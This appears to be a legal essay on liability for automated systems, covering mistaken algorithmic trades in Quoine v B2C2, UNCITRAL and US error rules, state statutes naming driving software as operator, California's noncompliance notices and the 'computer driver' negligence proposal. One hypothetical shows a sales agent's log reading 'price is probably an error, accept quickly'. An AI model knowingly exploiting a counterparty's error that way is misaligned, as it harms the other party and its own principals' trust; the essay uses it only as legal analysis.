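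The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal doubted that there was a relevant mistake. Both programs had worked as designed, and the price was the one they produced. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the platform would function properly, but this was a mistake about the circumstances of the trades, not their terms. The judges relied on an 1871 English case in which a racehorse trainer bought oats that he wrongly believed were old. Such a buyer is bound even if the seller knows of his mistake, unless the seller also knows that the buyer thinks the contract requires old oats.

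The majority nevertheless went on to consider what B2C2 knew:

1. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.
2. Neither trading party knew about the trades when the programs made them, so there was no point in asking what the parties themselves knew at that moment.
3. A deterministic program does what its programmer set it to do, so the court should examine the programmer's knowledge.
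4. The relevant period runs from the programming until the contract is formed. If Boonen had learned of Quoine's fault on April 18 and left the program running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted.
5. The question is whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept an offer at 10 BTC, and whether he was acting to take advantage of it.

The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual markets. Boonen thought trades at that price were unlikely and had not considered in detail how they might happen. The majority accepted this and concluded that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". His email did not help Quoine, since it showed only what he thought after the trades.

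### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that there had been no mistake about a term, so he relied on equity, the more flexible rules that courts developed to prevent unjust results. He objected that the majority's approach required Boonen to foresee these particular trades, or to believe that every conceivable trade at 10 BTC must be a mistake.

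Lord Mance proposed to ask whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have thought it was anything but a gross error. Boonen's email made the answer obvious. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could see almost at once that nothing extraordinary had happened in the market. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Lord Mance wrote, and people who use them have not agreed to accept whatever a malfunction produces.

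Quoine's carelessness did not change his mind. He pointed out that traders would still have expected a remedy if a mouse had eaten the cable. He was more concerned about outsiders. Under his approach, the trades would stand until someone set them aside, and a court could refuse to do so if B2C2's program had already resold the BTC to an innocent buyer. The program had sold almost a third of it on nine other exchanges before Quoine acted, but B2C2 did not argue that these sales prevented cancellation.

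The two approaches often agree. B2C2 would lose under both if Boonen had chosen 10 BTC hoping to profit from a broken system, and would win under both if ETH really had become 250 times more valuable overnight. They differ over an absurd trade that nobody planned.

The majority can say that these traders chose to deal through programs and did not bargain for a right to review the results. A court that later releases them from their contracts makes every automated trade less certain. The result also sensibly puts the loss, at least initially, on Quoine rather than B2C2, which had no part in the mistakes that led to it. Quoine forgot the update, missed the failure for six days and ran a platform that spent money its customers did not have.

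Under the majority's test, a programmer who picks a fallback price without considering when it might apply is safer than one who does consider this. A court can ask what the careless programmer should have known, but it must then also find unconscionable conduct, and carelessness is unlikely to qualify.

Lord Mance's test avoids this, though it would be difficult to apply to smaller errors. Any trader would recognise a price 250 times too high as a mistake, but traders would disagree about a price at twice the market rate for a volatile currency, and the loser would have a reason to sue. His approach still seems the better one if courts confine it to gross errors, especially since an exchange can remove much of the doubt by publishing a price range outside which it will cancel trades.

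### When no programmer chose the output

The majority could trace the price back to Boonen because he had put the number 10 into the program. UNCITRAL distinguishes deterministic systems like this one from non-deterministic systems, whose output in a particular case nobody can predict except within a range of probabilities. AI agents that bargain are usually non-deterministic.

In the paint deal, for example, nobody chose the price of $18 a tin, so asking what "the programmer" knew about it would not help a court. The trial judge in Quoine's case expected the law to develop on this point, especially for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". The problem also arises with offences that require intent, such as market manipulation.

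*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* (Tan, 2022) describes this as a gap in Singapore law. The paper focuses on neural networks, programs that learn numerical weights from data and use them to turn inputs into outputs. A network that keeps adjusting its weights after deployment may later respond differently to the same input, and even its programmers may be unable to explain why. Tan counts a network with fixed weights as deterministic because, in theory, it should always respond to the same input in the same way.

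This line is hard to apply to current AI agents. Many run on models whose weights stay fixed between releases, which would make them deterministic in Tan's sense. But these models commonly generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce two different orders. Even with the randomness turned off, no one could predict a future price by reading the weights. Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had chosen the rule that set the price, but a system can be repeatable without anyone having chosen such a rule.

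Tan would keep the existing doctrine but considers widening the grounds on which a court can find that a firm should have known of a mistake and behaved unconscionably. The change is meant to stop firms from using their systems' unpredictability to escape the law of mistake.

A court could also build on the majority's fourth step, which covers the knowledge of both the programmer and whoever is running the program. For an AI agent, the latter would be the firm that deployed it. The difficulty is that a firm that monitors its agent closely will learn of more mistakes than one that doesn't. Courts treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, but a firm that never set up any monitoring may not have done that.

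Lord Mance's test needs the least adaptation because it does not require a programmer who thought about the price. Suppose a sales agent's log contains the line "price is probably an error, accept quickly", and no human reads it until the next day. It would be hard to find anyone who knew of the error in time, as the majority's approach requires, but under Lord Mance's test the log would be good evidence that the error was obvious.

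### Article 8 of the Model Law

The UN Model Law also has a rule that does not depend on a programmer. It begins from the principle that a party using an automated system bears the risk of its output. Article 8 is an optional exception. The action still belongs to the user under article 7, but the other party may not rely on it if two conditions are met:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
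- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The first condition depends on what was reasonable to expect when the system acted, so a firm cannot satisfy it just by claiming it was surprised. UNCITRAL suggests looking at the type of transaction, the purpose of the contract and trade practice. Information the user received about the system may also matter, but less if the user could not easily understand it. The second condition protects a seller who filled what looked like an ordinary order.

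The article is aimed mainly at AI systems that work as designed but still produce something unexpected. It also covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders, but not human typing mistakes, which a separate UN convention covers. Parties can agree on a different rule, and an exchange can keep its own procedure for reversing erroneous trades. UNCITRAL made the article optional because existing law might already be adequate and a special rule could disturb basic principles of national contract law.

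Article 8 would not settle the central disagreement in Quoine's case. The buyers could probably satisfy the first condition, since nobody would reasonably expect to pay 250 times the market price. The second requires a court to imagine a reasonable person "in the same situation" as B2C2. Nobody at B2C2 was watching at midnight, but B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges. If the reasonable person can look at the prices on those exchanges, Quoine wins, as Lord Mance thought it should. If that person knows only what B2C2's absent staff knew, B2C2 probably wins. A legislature adopting article 8 should specify what information the reasonable person has.

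### The American rules

Section 10 of UETA covers errors in two situations. In the first, the parties have agreed on a security procedure for catching errors. A chain and a wholesaler might agree that each will check an automatic summary before an order becomes final. If one party follows the procedure and the other does not, but would have caught the error by following it, the party that followed it can avoid the effect of the error.

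The second rule protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. A shopper who types 100 instead of 1 on a website can undo the order if the site offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, as long as the shopper acts promptly and has not benefited from the goods. A seller cannot remove this right by contract.

Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read the second rule more broadly. They imagine an AI shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of 1, and argue that the customer can reverse the purchase if the assistant provided no way to correct the error. This reading would give the assistant's provider a good reason to add a confirmation screen. But it strains the rule's wording, since the assistant made the error, not the shopper. It could also leave the cost with a mug seller who had no control over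 how the assistant worked. Stern and Greenwood call the implications of these rules "largely untested".

Neither rule helps when two firms' agents make a bad deal without any agreed procedure. The ordinary law of mistake then applies. As Stern and Greenwood summarise section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a party can escape on the basis of its own mistake if:

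- the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract;
- it had a material effect that harmed that party;
- that party does not bear the risk of the mistake; and
- the other side knew or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

The last condition is somewhat more generous than article 8, because an extreme enough result can be enough even if the other side had no reason to suspect anything. The third condition may be the main obstacle for users of AI agents. People know that these systems sometimes depart from their instructions, so a court could decide that anyone who uses one accepts that risk.

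Virginia has a looser rule for contracts about software and other computer information. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), two electronic agents can form a contract, but a court may grant "appropriate relief" if their operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". The section does not define an electronic mistake or require that anyone knew of it. A Virginia judge could therefore reach Lord Mance's result without deciding whose mind to examine. This discretion also makes it hard for firms to predict which of their contracts a court will uphold.

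### A passenger called "not yet known"

Sometimes a court can resolve a dispute by interpreting the parties' messages, without applying the law of mistake. In *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012), the German Federal Court of Justice considered an airline's automated reply to a very odd electronic request to book a flight.

In September 2009 a man booked return flights from Dresden to Larnaca, in Cyprus, for himself and a companion he had not yet chosen. He typed "noch unbekannt", German for "not yet known", as the second passenger's first name and surname. The form warned that customers could not change names after booking and that names had to match the travellers' identity documents. The airline's system still confirmed a seat for "Mr. Noch unbekannt" and charged €365.42 for the two passengers. When the man phoned with a real name, the airline treated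 this as a forbidden name change. He flew alone and sued for a refund of the second fare and compensation for denied boarding.

The two messages appeared to match, since the confirmation repeated what he had typed, but the court looked further. It held that a statement made through a computer system comes from the person or company using the system. It also held that the statement's meaning depends on how a human recipient could understand it in good faith and in light of ordinary practice, not on how the system was likely to process it.

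A human at the airline would have realised that the customer wanted to name the passenger later. A customer who had read the warning could not reasonably take the automated confirmation as permission to do so. The parties had never agreed on who would travel, so there was no contract for the second seat. The airline had to refund €182.71 and pay part of the customer's legal costs, but it owed no compensation for denied boarding because he had no valid booking for that seat.

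Virginia's rule for a human dealing with an electronic agent would point to a different result if it applied to flights. Under that rule, the person's actions can form a contract, but the contract leaves out any term that the person had reason to know the program could not react to. The traveller might then have bought a seat without the right to name anyone for it, and lost his €182.71. The German solution is fairer to him and costs the airline little, since the airline did not show that his entry had lost it another booking. That solution is less useful for a case like Quoine's, where a price of 10 BTC meant exactly what it appeared to mean.

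### Four stepladders or 400

Suppose the manager of the hardware chain asks its AI agent to buy 4 stepladders for the staff. The usual price is $30 each, so the manager expects to spend $120. The agent orders 400 from the wholesaler, whose own agent confirms the order overnight. The bill is $12,000.

Now suppose that the wholesaler's system quotes $0.30 by mistake. The agent still buys 400, but the bill is $120, exactly what the manager had in mind. The likely results are as follows, assuming that no other agreement or rule applies:

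| | Quoine majority | Lord Mance | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 each, order looks normal | Chain pays $12,000 | Chain pays $12,000 | Chain pays $12,000 |
| $30 each, wholesaler's night manager spots the error before confirmation | Chain escapes | Chain escapes | Chain escapes |
| $30 each, order note says "4 ladders for staff", nobody reads it | Chain probably pays | Chain probably escapes | Depends on whether the wholesaler should have known what the note said |
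| $0.30 each by mistake, nobody at the chain notices | Wholesaler probably has to deliver | Wholesaler can probably cancel | Depends on whether the chain should have known the usual price |

In the first row, a wholesaler has no reason to question a hardware chain's order for 400 stepladders. The chain bears the risk because it chose the software agent. In the second row, the wholesaler's night manager knows that the chain does not want 400 and lets the sale go through anyway. It makes no difference that software sent the confirmation, because a person who could have stopped the sale knew of the mistake in time.

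The chain's $10,000 spending limit works in the same way. If the manager set it privately, the wholesaler could not have known that a $12,000 order exceeded it. If the chain had registered the limit with the wholesaler, the wholesaler would find it very hard to claim that the order looked normal.

At $0.30, the chain may be happy to keep the 400 ladders, while the wholesaler has lost $11,880 in revenue and wants to cancel. The outcome now depends on whether the chain knew of the wholesaler's mistake. In Singapore, a human buyer who realised that the price was wrong could not enforce the sale, and the Court of Appeal applied that rule to mispriced online goods in 2005. Under the majority's approach, a chain whose agent bought the ladders while everyone slept is in a stronger position than that buyer, unless someone had set the agent to look for pricing errors.

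If the wholesaler deliberately cut the price to $0.30 to clear its warehouse, it made no mistake, so its claim fails and it has to deliver all 400.

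## Statutes that make driving software the operator of a vehicle

When a purchasing program makes a bad deal, a court can usually find a firm behind the program that wanted to buy something. Traffic law, by contrast, assumes a person at the wheel. The driver must stop at a red light, hold a licence and show it to any officer who asks. If the driver breaks the rules, a court can impose a fine and the state can take the licence away. When nobody is at the wheel, a legislature has to decide whether that is itself illegal, and who has committed an offence if the car runs a red light.

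Some American states treat the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, as the driver or operator. This gives the vehicle a legal driver when no human is driving, but whether anyone can be charged with an offense depends on the rest of the statute.

Suppose a teacher buys a car with an automated driving system (ADS). The car's maker wrote the driving software and updates it over the internet. One night, the car runs a red light in front of a police officer while the system is engaged and the teacher is asleep in the back. Nobody is hurt, so the only question is who gets the ticket.

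### The 2016 letter to Google

A well-known official interpretation of "driver" came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for new vehicles but does not set traffic rules. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet these standards. Many of the standards use the driver as a reference point, for example by requiring certain controls to be within the driver's reach. In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how to apply them to a car it was designing without a steering wheel or pedals.

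Federal regulations define the driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system". Nobody in Google's car could fit that description. Google suggested several readings. One was that "driver" had no meaning for such a car, so standards mentioning a driver would not apply. Another was that it meant the self-driving system. In its reply the following February, NHTSA (2016) chose the self-driving system. The agency reasoned that if no occupant can drive, it makes more sense to treat the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

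Treating the system as the driver was stricter than Google's first reading, under which some requirements would not have applied. Those requirements stayed in force, and Google had to show that a computer could meet rules written for a human body. The brake standard, for instance, requires a foot control, and NHTSA concluded that the design did not comply because the system, as the driver, could not operate a control by foot. The turn signals switched themselves off in much the way the standard was meant to ensure, but the standard also requires a manual control, which the car lacked.

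NHTSA agreed that it was enough for the system to operate the controls that a driver must be able to reach. But it had no test of whether the system could do so, so it declined to treat the car as compliant. It told Google to apply for exemptions in the meantime, because an interpretation cannot override the plain words of a regulation. It also limited its answers to the facts in Google's letter.

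*U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (Insurance Journal, 2016) reports that Anthony Foxx, then the US transportation secretary, called the reading "significant" but added that manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met federal standards. Google was therefore answerable from the start, since it would certify the car, and NHTSA could test it and pursue a recall if it was defective. The letter supports calling software a driver, but it does not determine who pays a traffic fine, which is a matter of state law.

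### States that name the software

Alabama comes closest to naming the software and stopping there. Under the Alabama Code's *When automated driving system deemed to be operator of an ADS-equipped vehicle* (2024), which took effect on October 1, 2024, the ADS counts as the operator for traffic-law purposes if three conditions hold:

1. The system is engaged and solely responsible for driving.
2. Its operation and maintenance are as the vehicle's manufacturer intended.
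3. The vehicle has not issued a request to intervene, which is an alert telling a human to take over.

If the teacher's car meets all three, the software was the operator that ran the light, but the section doesn't make anybody answer for it. Kelsen's rewriting produces a sentence with a blank: "When an ADS runs a red light, the offender is ____." The officer has to look elsewhere in Alabama law for someone to hold responsible, and the clause may make that harder, because the teacher and the maker can each reply that the legislature has already decided the software was the operator.

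Because the section applies "unless the context otherwise requires", a judge could hold that a provision about paying fines requires an operator that can pay. The judge would still have to choose between the teacher and the maker, with no guidance from the section.

Under these conditions, the software might no longer count as the operator if the teacher had skipped a service that the maker requires, and the section names no other operator. A police officer at the roadside cannot check the service history. The third condition works when someone is ready at the wheel, because that person becomes the driver in the ordinary sense by taking over. But the software stops being the operator as soon as the alert goes out, even if it is still steering and the only person in the car is asleep.

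Alabama requires at least $100,000 of liability cover for a private car that can drive itself without human backup, and $1 million if a commercial entity operates it, according to *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. This insurance may help injured people who bring civil claims, though those claims depend on separate rules about negligence. The requirement does not establish whom an officer should name on a traffic ticket.

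The South Dakota Legislature's *Automated driving system* (2024) adopts the same fiction, making an engaged ADS "the driver and operator" for assessing compliance with traffic law. The statute also grants the system a licence and requires it to perform electronically any physical acts the law requires of a driver. For state traffic rules, this requirement avoids the kind of difficulty that NHTSA had with the foot brake. The law imputes the vehicle's violations to its owner, "who may be charged and convicted".

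Under the rewritten rule, the owner of a car is guilty when its automated driving system (ADS) runs a red light. South Dakota can convict the owner, but this section imposes no penalty on the maker, which wrote the software and is the only one able to correct it.

Holding the owner responsible has some merit. The number plate identifies the owner, and buyers who might be convicted for a car's driving have a reason to demand promises from its maker. But convicting owners is a harsh way to encourage such demands. The teacher bought a car that the state treats as a licensed driver, and could no more have prevented the violation than a bus passenger could.

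### States that name a person

Texas reverses the fiction. Under the Texas Transportation Code's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle*, in the wording current in January 2024, "the owner of the automated driving system is considered the operator", whether or not that person is in the car. The law treats the software only as licensed to drive. This is still a fiction, but it makes the operator someone who can receive a ticket.

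For the teacher, the outcome depends on what it means to own an ADS. The teacher owns the car and its computers, but the maker has probably kept its rights in the software and only licenses it to the teacher. Each could therefore argue that the other owns the ADS. This problem doesn't arise for a robotaxi company that builds its own software and owns its cars.

The Texas clause also applies "solely" to compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws, so it does not settle who was negligent when someone is injured in a crash. In 2025, Texas Senate Bill 2807 added a requirement that companies get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department to run driverless vehicles commercially. The department can penalise a company by suspending or restricting its authorisation, whereas withdrawing a licence that a statute confers on software is of little use as a sanction if nobody loses anything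 as a result.

The Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act is meant to prevent arguments over ownership by requiring someone to volunteer to answer for the driving software. The commissioners who wrote UETA completed it in 2019, also for states to adopt. ATPRC (2021), a transport policy research centre at the University of Alabama, summarised it for that state three years before Alabama adopted its own, very different clause.

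The central figure is the "automated-driving provider", and the Act works in three steps:

1. A company declares to the state that it is the provider. It must have played a substantial part in developing the ADS, and must either have submitted a safety self-assessment to NHTSA or be a manufacturer registered there. It makes the declaration under penalty of perjury and certifies that its vehicles can obey the rules of the road.
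2. The provider designates the particular vehicles for which it will answer.
3. The owner registers the vehicle. The state will not register an automated vehicle that no provider has designated.

The provider is then the exclusive driver whenever the system is driving. ATPRC describes such vehicles as "driven not by individuals or even computers but by companies". This is also a fiction, since a company, like Google's computer, has no feet. But the maker of the teacher's car agreed in advance to be the driver, so it should receive the ticket.

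The Uniform Act is stronger than the Texas clause because it requires a responsible company before a car can get a number plate. A Texas court might have to work out who owned the system after the car has run a red light. The provider also appoints the state agency to accept legal papers on its behalf, so a company based elsewhere cannot avoid a case by being hard to find.

Under the Act, automated operation continues until a human ends it, even if the hardware or software fails. This rule is better for a sleeping passenger than Alabama's, because the company remains the driver when its system gets into difficulty. The Act requires only reasonable steps to comply with the rules of the road, and a provider does not break the law merely by designing a car that could cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard.

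The scheme has weak points. If the provider dissolves, the designation ends, and the state may no longer register the teacher's car for automated driving. If the teacher takes the car into a state without a similar law, that state's definition of "driver" applies.

### The British scheme

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also assigns responsibility to a company in advance, but it changes the legal position of the person in the driving seat as well. The government authorises a type of vehicle as self-driving only if an "authorised self-driving entity" will answer for how the vehicle drives. The entity, which might be the manufacturer or the software developer, must be of good repute and have the money and competence for the job.

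Someone who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge". That person is immune from prosecution for offences arising from the way the car drives. The immunity does not cover other duties, such as insuring the car, and it ends if the car signals the user to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out. Alabama's third condition has no such grace period. A licensed operator must oversee any journey with no user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi trip.

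If the teacher had been in the driving seat when the car ran the light, the teacher could not be convicted. The Act treats the vehicle as having committed a "traffic infraction", a fiction that lets regulators compare its conduct with a human driver's. They can then impose a financial penalty on the entity or require it to correct the problem, and in a serious case they can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A firm commits a separate offence if it withholds safety information from regulators or gives them false safety information.

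The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but most of this depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government announced plans to allow pilot passenger services without a safety driver from spring 2026 and to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027. Britain is therefore a useful example of how to write such a rule, but there is little evidence yet of how it works in practice.

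### California's notices of noncompliance

An early version of California's Assembly Bill 1777 would have made manufacturers liable in traffic court for violations by their vehicles. The Judicial Council, the policymaking body of the state's courts, opposed it. Jasperson (2024) set out the reasons in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024*.

When people ignore their fines, traffic courts suspend their driving licences or take money from their wages, and it was unclear how either would work on a car company. A citation might also never reach the right office, while the car went on making the same mistake and collecting more citations. The council wanted the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to handle the matter instead, and it dropped its opposition once the legislature removed the courts from the bill.

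The worry about collecting money is not very convincing, since companies regularly pay court fines and a legislature can design penalties for them. The complaint about delay is more convincing, because a manufacturer whose software misreads a junction should not have to wait months for a conviction to learn of the problem.

Since July 1, 2026, an officer in California who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Under the regulations in the state DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the officer records the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate and the fact that the system was engaged. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving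 it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous.

Unlike a citation, a notice does not charge anybody with an offence and cannot lead to a conviction or a fine. Under section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code, a notice does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can still dispute that the violation happened.

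The DMV can demand video, sensor data and the system's steering and braking commands. It can also require the manufacturer to explain the cause of an incident and what it has done to prevent a recurrence. Waymo reviewed the San Bruno U-turn voluntarily, but it would now have to answer if the DMV asked.

Critics complained in 2024 that the bill did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice, or to one that failed to pass it on, the truckers' magazine *Land Line* reported. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) addresses the second complaint, stating that the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that fails to pass on a notice. The violation itself has no fixed penalty, so its consequences are harder for a manufacturer to predict. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, said in a *Miami Herald*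 story that the department reviews each notice, investigates if necessary and decides what correction is needed.

### Who gets the ticket

The table follows the teacher's car through each set of rules. For the UK, it moves the teacher to the driving seat.

| | Who counts as driver or operator | Who receives the citation or notice | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | The ADS | The section names nobody | The section names nobody |
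| South Dakota | The ADS | The teacher, as owner of the car | The teacher |
| Texas | The owner of the ADS | The teacher or the maker, depending on who owns the system | The same person |
| Uniform Act | The maker, as declared provider | The maker | The maker |
| UK Act | No deemed driver; the authorised entity answers for the driving | The maker, if it is the authorised entity | The maker, if regulators impose a penalty |
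| California | The notice rule does not decide | The maker | Nobody, unless the DMV acts against the permit |

If the car were a robotaxi owned by the company that developed its software, that company would be answerable under South Dakota and Texas law, as it would under the Uniform Act and California's notice. Only Alabama's section would still not identify who is responsible. The differences are therefore easy to overlook while most driverless cars are company taxis, but they will matter much more when people buy their own. For private cars, the Uniform Act works best on paper, because it penalizes the firm that can change the software.

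### The freeway order

California's system relies on the DMV's power over permits. When cars belonging to the robotaxi firm Cruise blocked emergency vehicles and stalled at junctions in 2023, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the firm's permit, according to a California State Assembly committee paper. The DMV can now also restrict where and when a fleet operates. Mixon lists possible limits, including limits on road type, time of day and weather.

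In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which the highway patrol slows traffic in all lanes behind it. Similar incidents in construction zones on May 18 had already led to restrictions and corrective work. Groveman told KQED that the repeated incursions made Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

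According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the order took effect on November 11 as a change to Waymo's deployment permit. It remains in force until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Under DMV regulations, a manufacturer can request a hearing on certain permit orders, but the request does not suspend the order.

The consequences soon went beyond California. Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The pause included Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. Waymo then recalled its robotaxis to correct how they handled closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. It made the correction through a software update (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

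The DMV found a danger and restricted the company that controlled the cars, which no traffic fine would have done. It did not have to decide whether the software was a driver, or convict anyone of ignoring a road closure. This approach is well suited to a fault that thousands of vehicles share, but the problem returned after the May corrections, which suggests that the DMV's first intervention was not enough.

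It is less well suited to the teacher's red light. One violation by one car would rarely justify restricting a permit, so it would probably carry no penalty in California, while a human driver would be fined for the same thing. Perhaps this is acceptable if the DMV notices patterns and acts on them early, but the public has to trust the department to do so, whereas a citation penalizes each proven offence.

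### Parking fines, which need no driver

The owner of a car is billed for its parking tickets, so it doesn't matter whether the software counts as the operator. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) found that Waymo cars in San Francisco received 589 parking tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and 4,131 in 2026 up to July 19. Waymo says it pays them "like any other driver", according to Electrek (2026).

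A legislature could extend this method to moving violations and drop the deemed operator. Some states already send a civil penalty to a vehicle's registered owner when a camera records the vehicle running a red light. Under such a law, the teacher would owe a civil penalty instead of receiving South Dakota's conviction.

San Francisco's figures also show the limits of making an owner pay. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports $957,008 in fines since the start of 2025, or about $115 a ticket. That is about $800 over more than 18 months for each of the roughly 1,200 cars Waymo now has in the Bay Area, though the fleet was smaller for part of that time.

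Herger thinks the city deserves much of the blame, because it gives taxis too few legal places to stop near their passengers' destinations. That is a fair point, and it may explain why the tickets cluster. Waymo cars received 577 at a single address near Fisherman's Wharf. The company could presumably program its cars to stop somewhere else, but it may prefer to pay $115 per ticket to keep its passengers happy.

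## Negligence and guilt when no human made the decision

The teacher's car ran a red light without hurting anyone, so only a ticket was at stake. If the car had hit a pedestrian in the crosswalk, the victim would want compensation, and if the victim had died, a prosecutor might want to charge somebody with homicide. The victim's lawyer would normally have to prove that a person was careless or that the car was defective, and the prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant had a guilty state of mind. Each of these is harder to prove when software was driving.

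### What the pedestrian and the prosecutor must prove

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines negligence as behaviour that falls short of the care an ordinarily prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her a loss. This is usually easy to prove against a human who runs a red light, because breaking a traffic law without an excuse generally counts as negligence in itself.

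Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian while the teacher riding in it is asleep, as the car's maker allows. The software owes nobody a duty, since it is not a legal person. The maker's engineers were not driving, so the pedestrian would have to show that they were careless in their work on the car, perhaps years before the crash.

A product is defective if it has a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design, or inadequate instructions or warnings. Every copy of a program is normally the same, so the pedestrian would probably argue that the design was unsafe. She would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Driving software can fail this test, but proving it is difficult because a system that learned to drive from data may contain no line of code that an expert can identify as the mistake.

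Crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, requires that the defendant acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that all of these except negligence depend on what was actually in the defendant's mind. A reckless driver, for example, is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway. If a self-driving car hits someone at a crossing, there is no accepted way to prove that the driving system was aware of the risk in this sense, and its engineers were not thinking about that crossing.

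### The computer driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, want to give the pedestrian back her simple negligence claim. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, ask legislatures to create a category called the "computer driver", which they openly describe as a legal fiction. Their reasoning goes like this:

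1. A computer that steers a car on public roads has taken over a human driver's job, so other road users should be able to expect the same care from it.
2. The computer driver is negligent if it drives in a way that would be negligent for an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances.
3. The manufacturer pays for that negligence, because it is the one that needs a reason to make the software safe.
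4. The usual defences still apply, including the defence that the injured person was partly to blame.

Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, uses a "reasonable driver" as the standard rather than an "average driver". The difference is considerable because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. As Koopman and Widen put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide", so a good safety record does not excuse a particular crash.

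The best argument for making the manufacturer pay is a comparison in Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*. A streetcar driver wrongly thinks the light has turned green, pulls away and hits somebody. The victim can claim compensation from the company that employs the driver. If the company replaces the driver with software that makes the same mistake, there is no careless employee on whose negligence the victim can base a claim. It would be strange if the company could reduce what it owes people by replacing a driver with software.

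Washington State's *House Bill 2444* defines the manufacturer as the last entity in the development and supply chain with a substantive ability to prevent or mitigate the computer driver's negligence. This definition is meant to identify one payer when several firms built the car. Firms may still argue over who qualifies, since a carmaker that buys its driving software from a supplier may be unable to change the code but could have refused to install it.

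### One crash under two rules

Koopman and Widen discuss a crash much like the teacher's. A licensed driver is asleep in a reclining seat that the manufacturer provided for sleeping, and the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk. In their example, the police arrest the driver. Suppose instead that the pedestrian survives and sues the manufacturer.

| What she must prove | Computer driver rule | Product liability for a bad design |
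|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The car entered the crossing on red, and a careful human would have stopped | The design was unsafe, usually because a reasonable alternative existed |
| Cause | Running the light caused her injuries | The design made the car run the light, which caused her injuries |
| Likely evidence | Video, witnesses and a record that the system was engaged | The same, plus expert analysis of the software and how the maker tested it |
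| Loss | Her medical bills, lost earnings and so on | The same |

If a victim's injuries are severe, a lawyer might be willing to pay for the experts a product liability case needs and wait to recover the cost. For a victim with a broken wrist and $20,000 in losses, the experts could easily cost more than the claim is worth. Koopman told a US House subcommittee that product liability should be a last resort, not the only remedy, after a self-driving car runs a red light (Koopman, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*).

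The contrast is slightly smaller in practice, because courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from a malfunction that would not ordinarily happen without one. Driving straight through a red light may count as such a malfunction. The inference would help her less if the car had made a misjudgement that human drivers also make, such as turning too close in front of oncoming traffic.

### Splitting a million dollars

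Koopman and Widen describe a crash of that kind, based on a real accident. A robotaxi turned left at night across the path of a speeding car. Its software had predicted that the other car would slow down and turn, as a lane marking required. When the car kept coming, the robotaxi made an emergency stop in its lane and the two collided.

Suppose the speeding driver lost $1 million, and a jury puts 70 per cent of the fault on the computer driver and 30 per cent on the human. What the driver recovers depends on the state's existing rules, which the proposal leaves alone:

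| State's rule | Machine 70%, human 30% | Machine 30%, human 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault: the award falls by the claimant's share | $700,000 | $300,000 |
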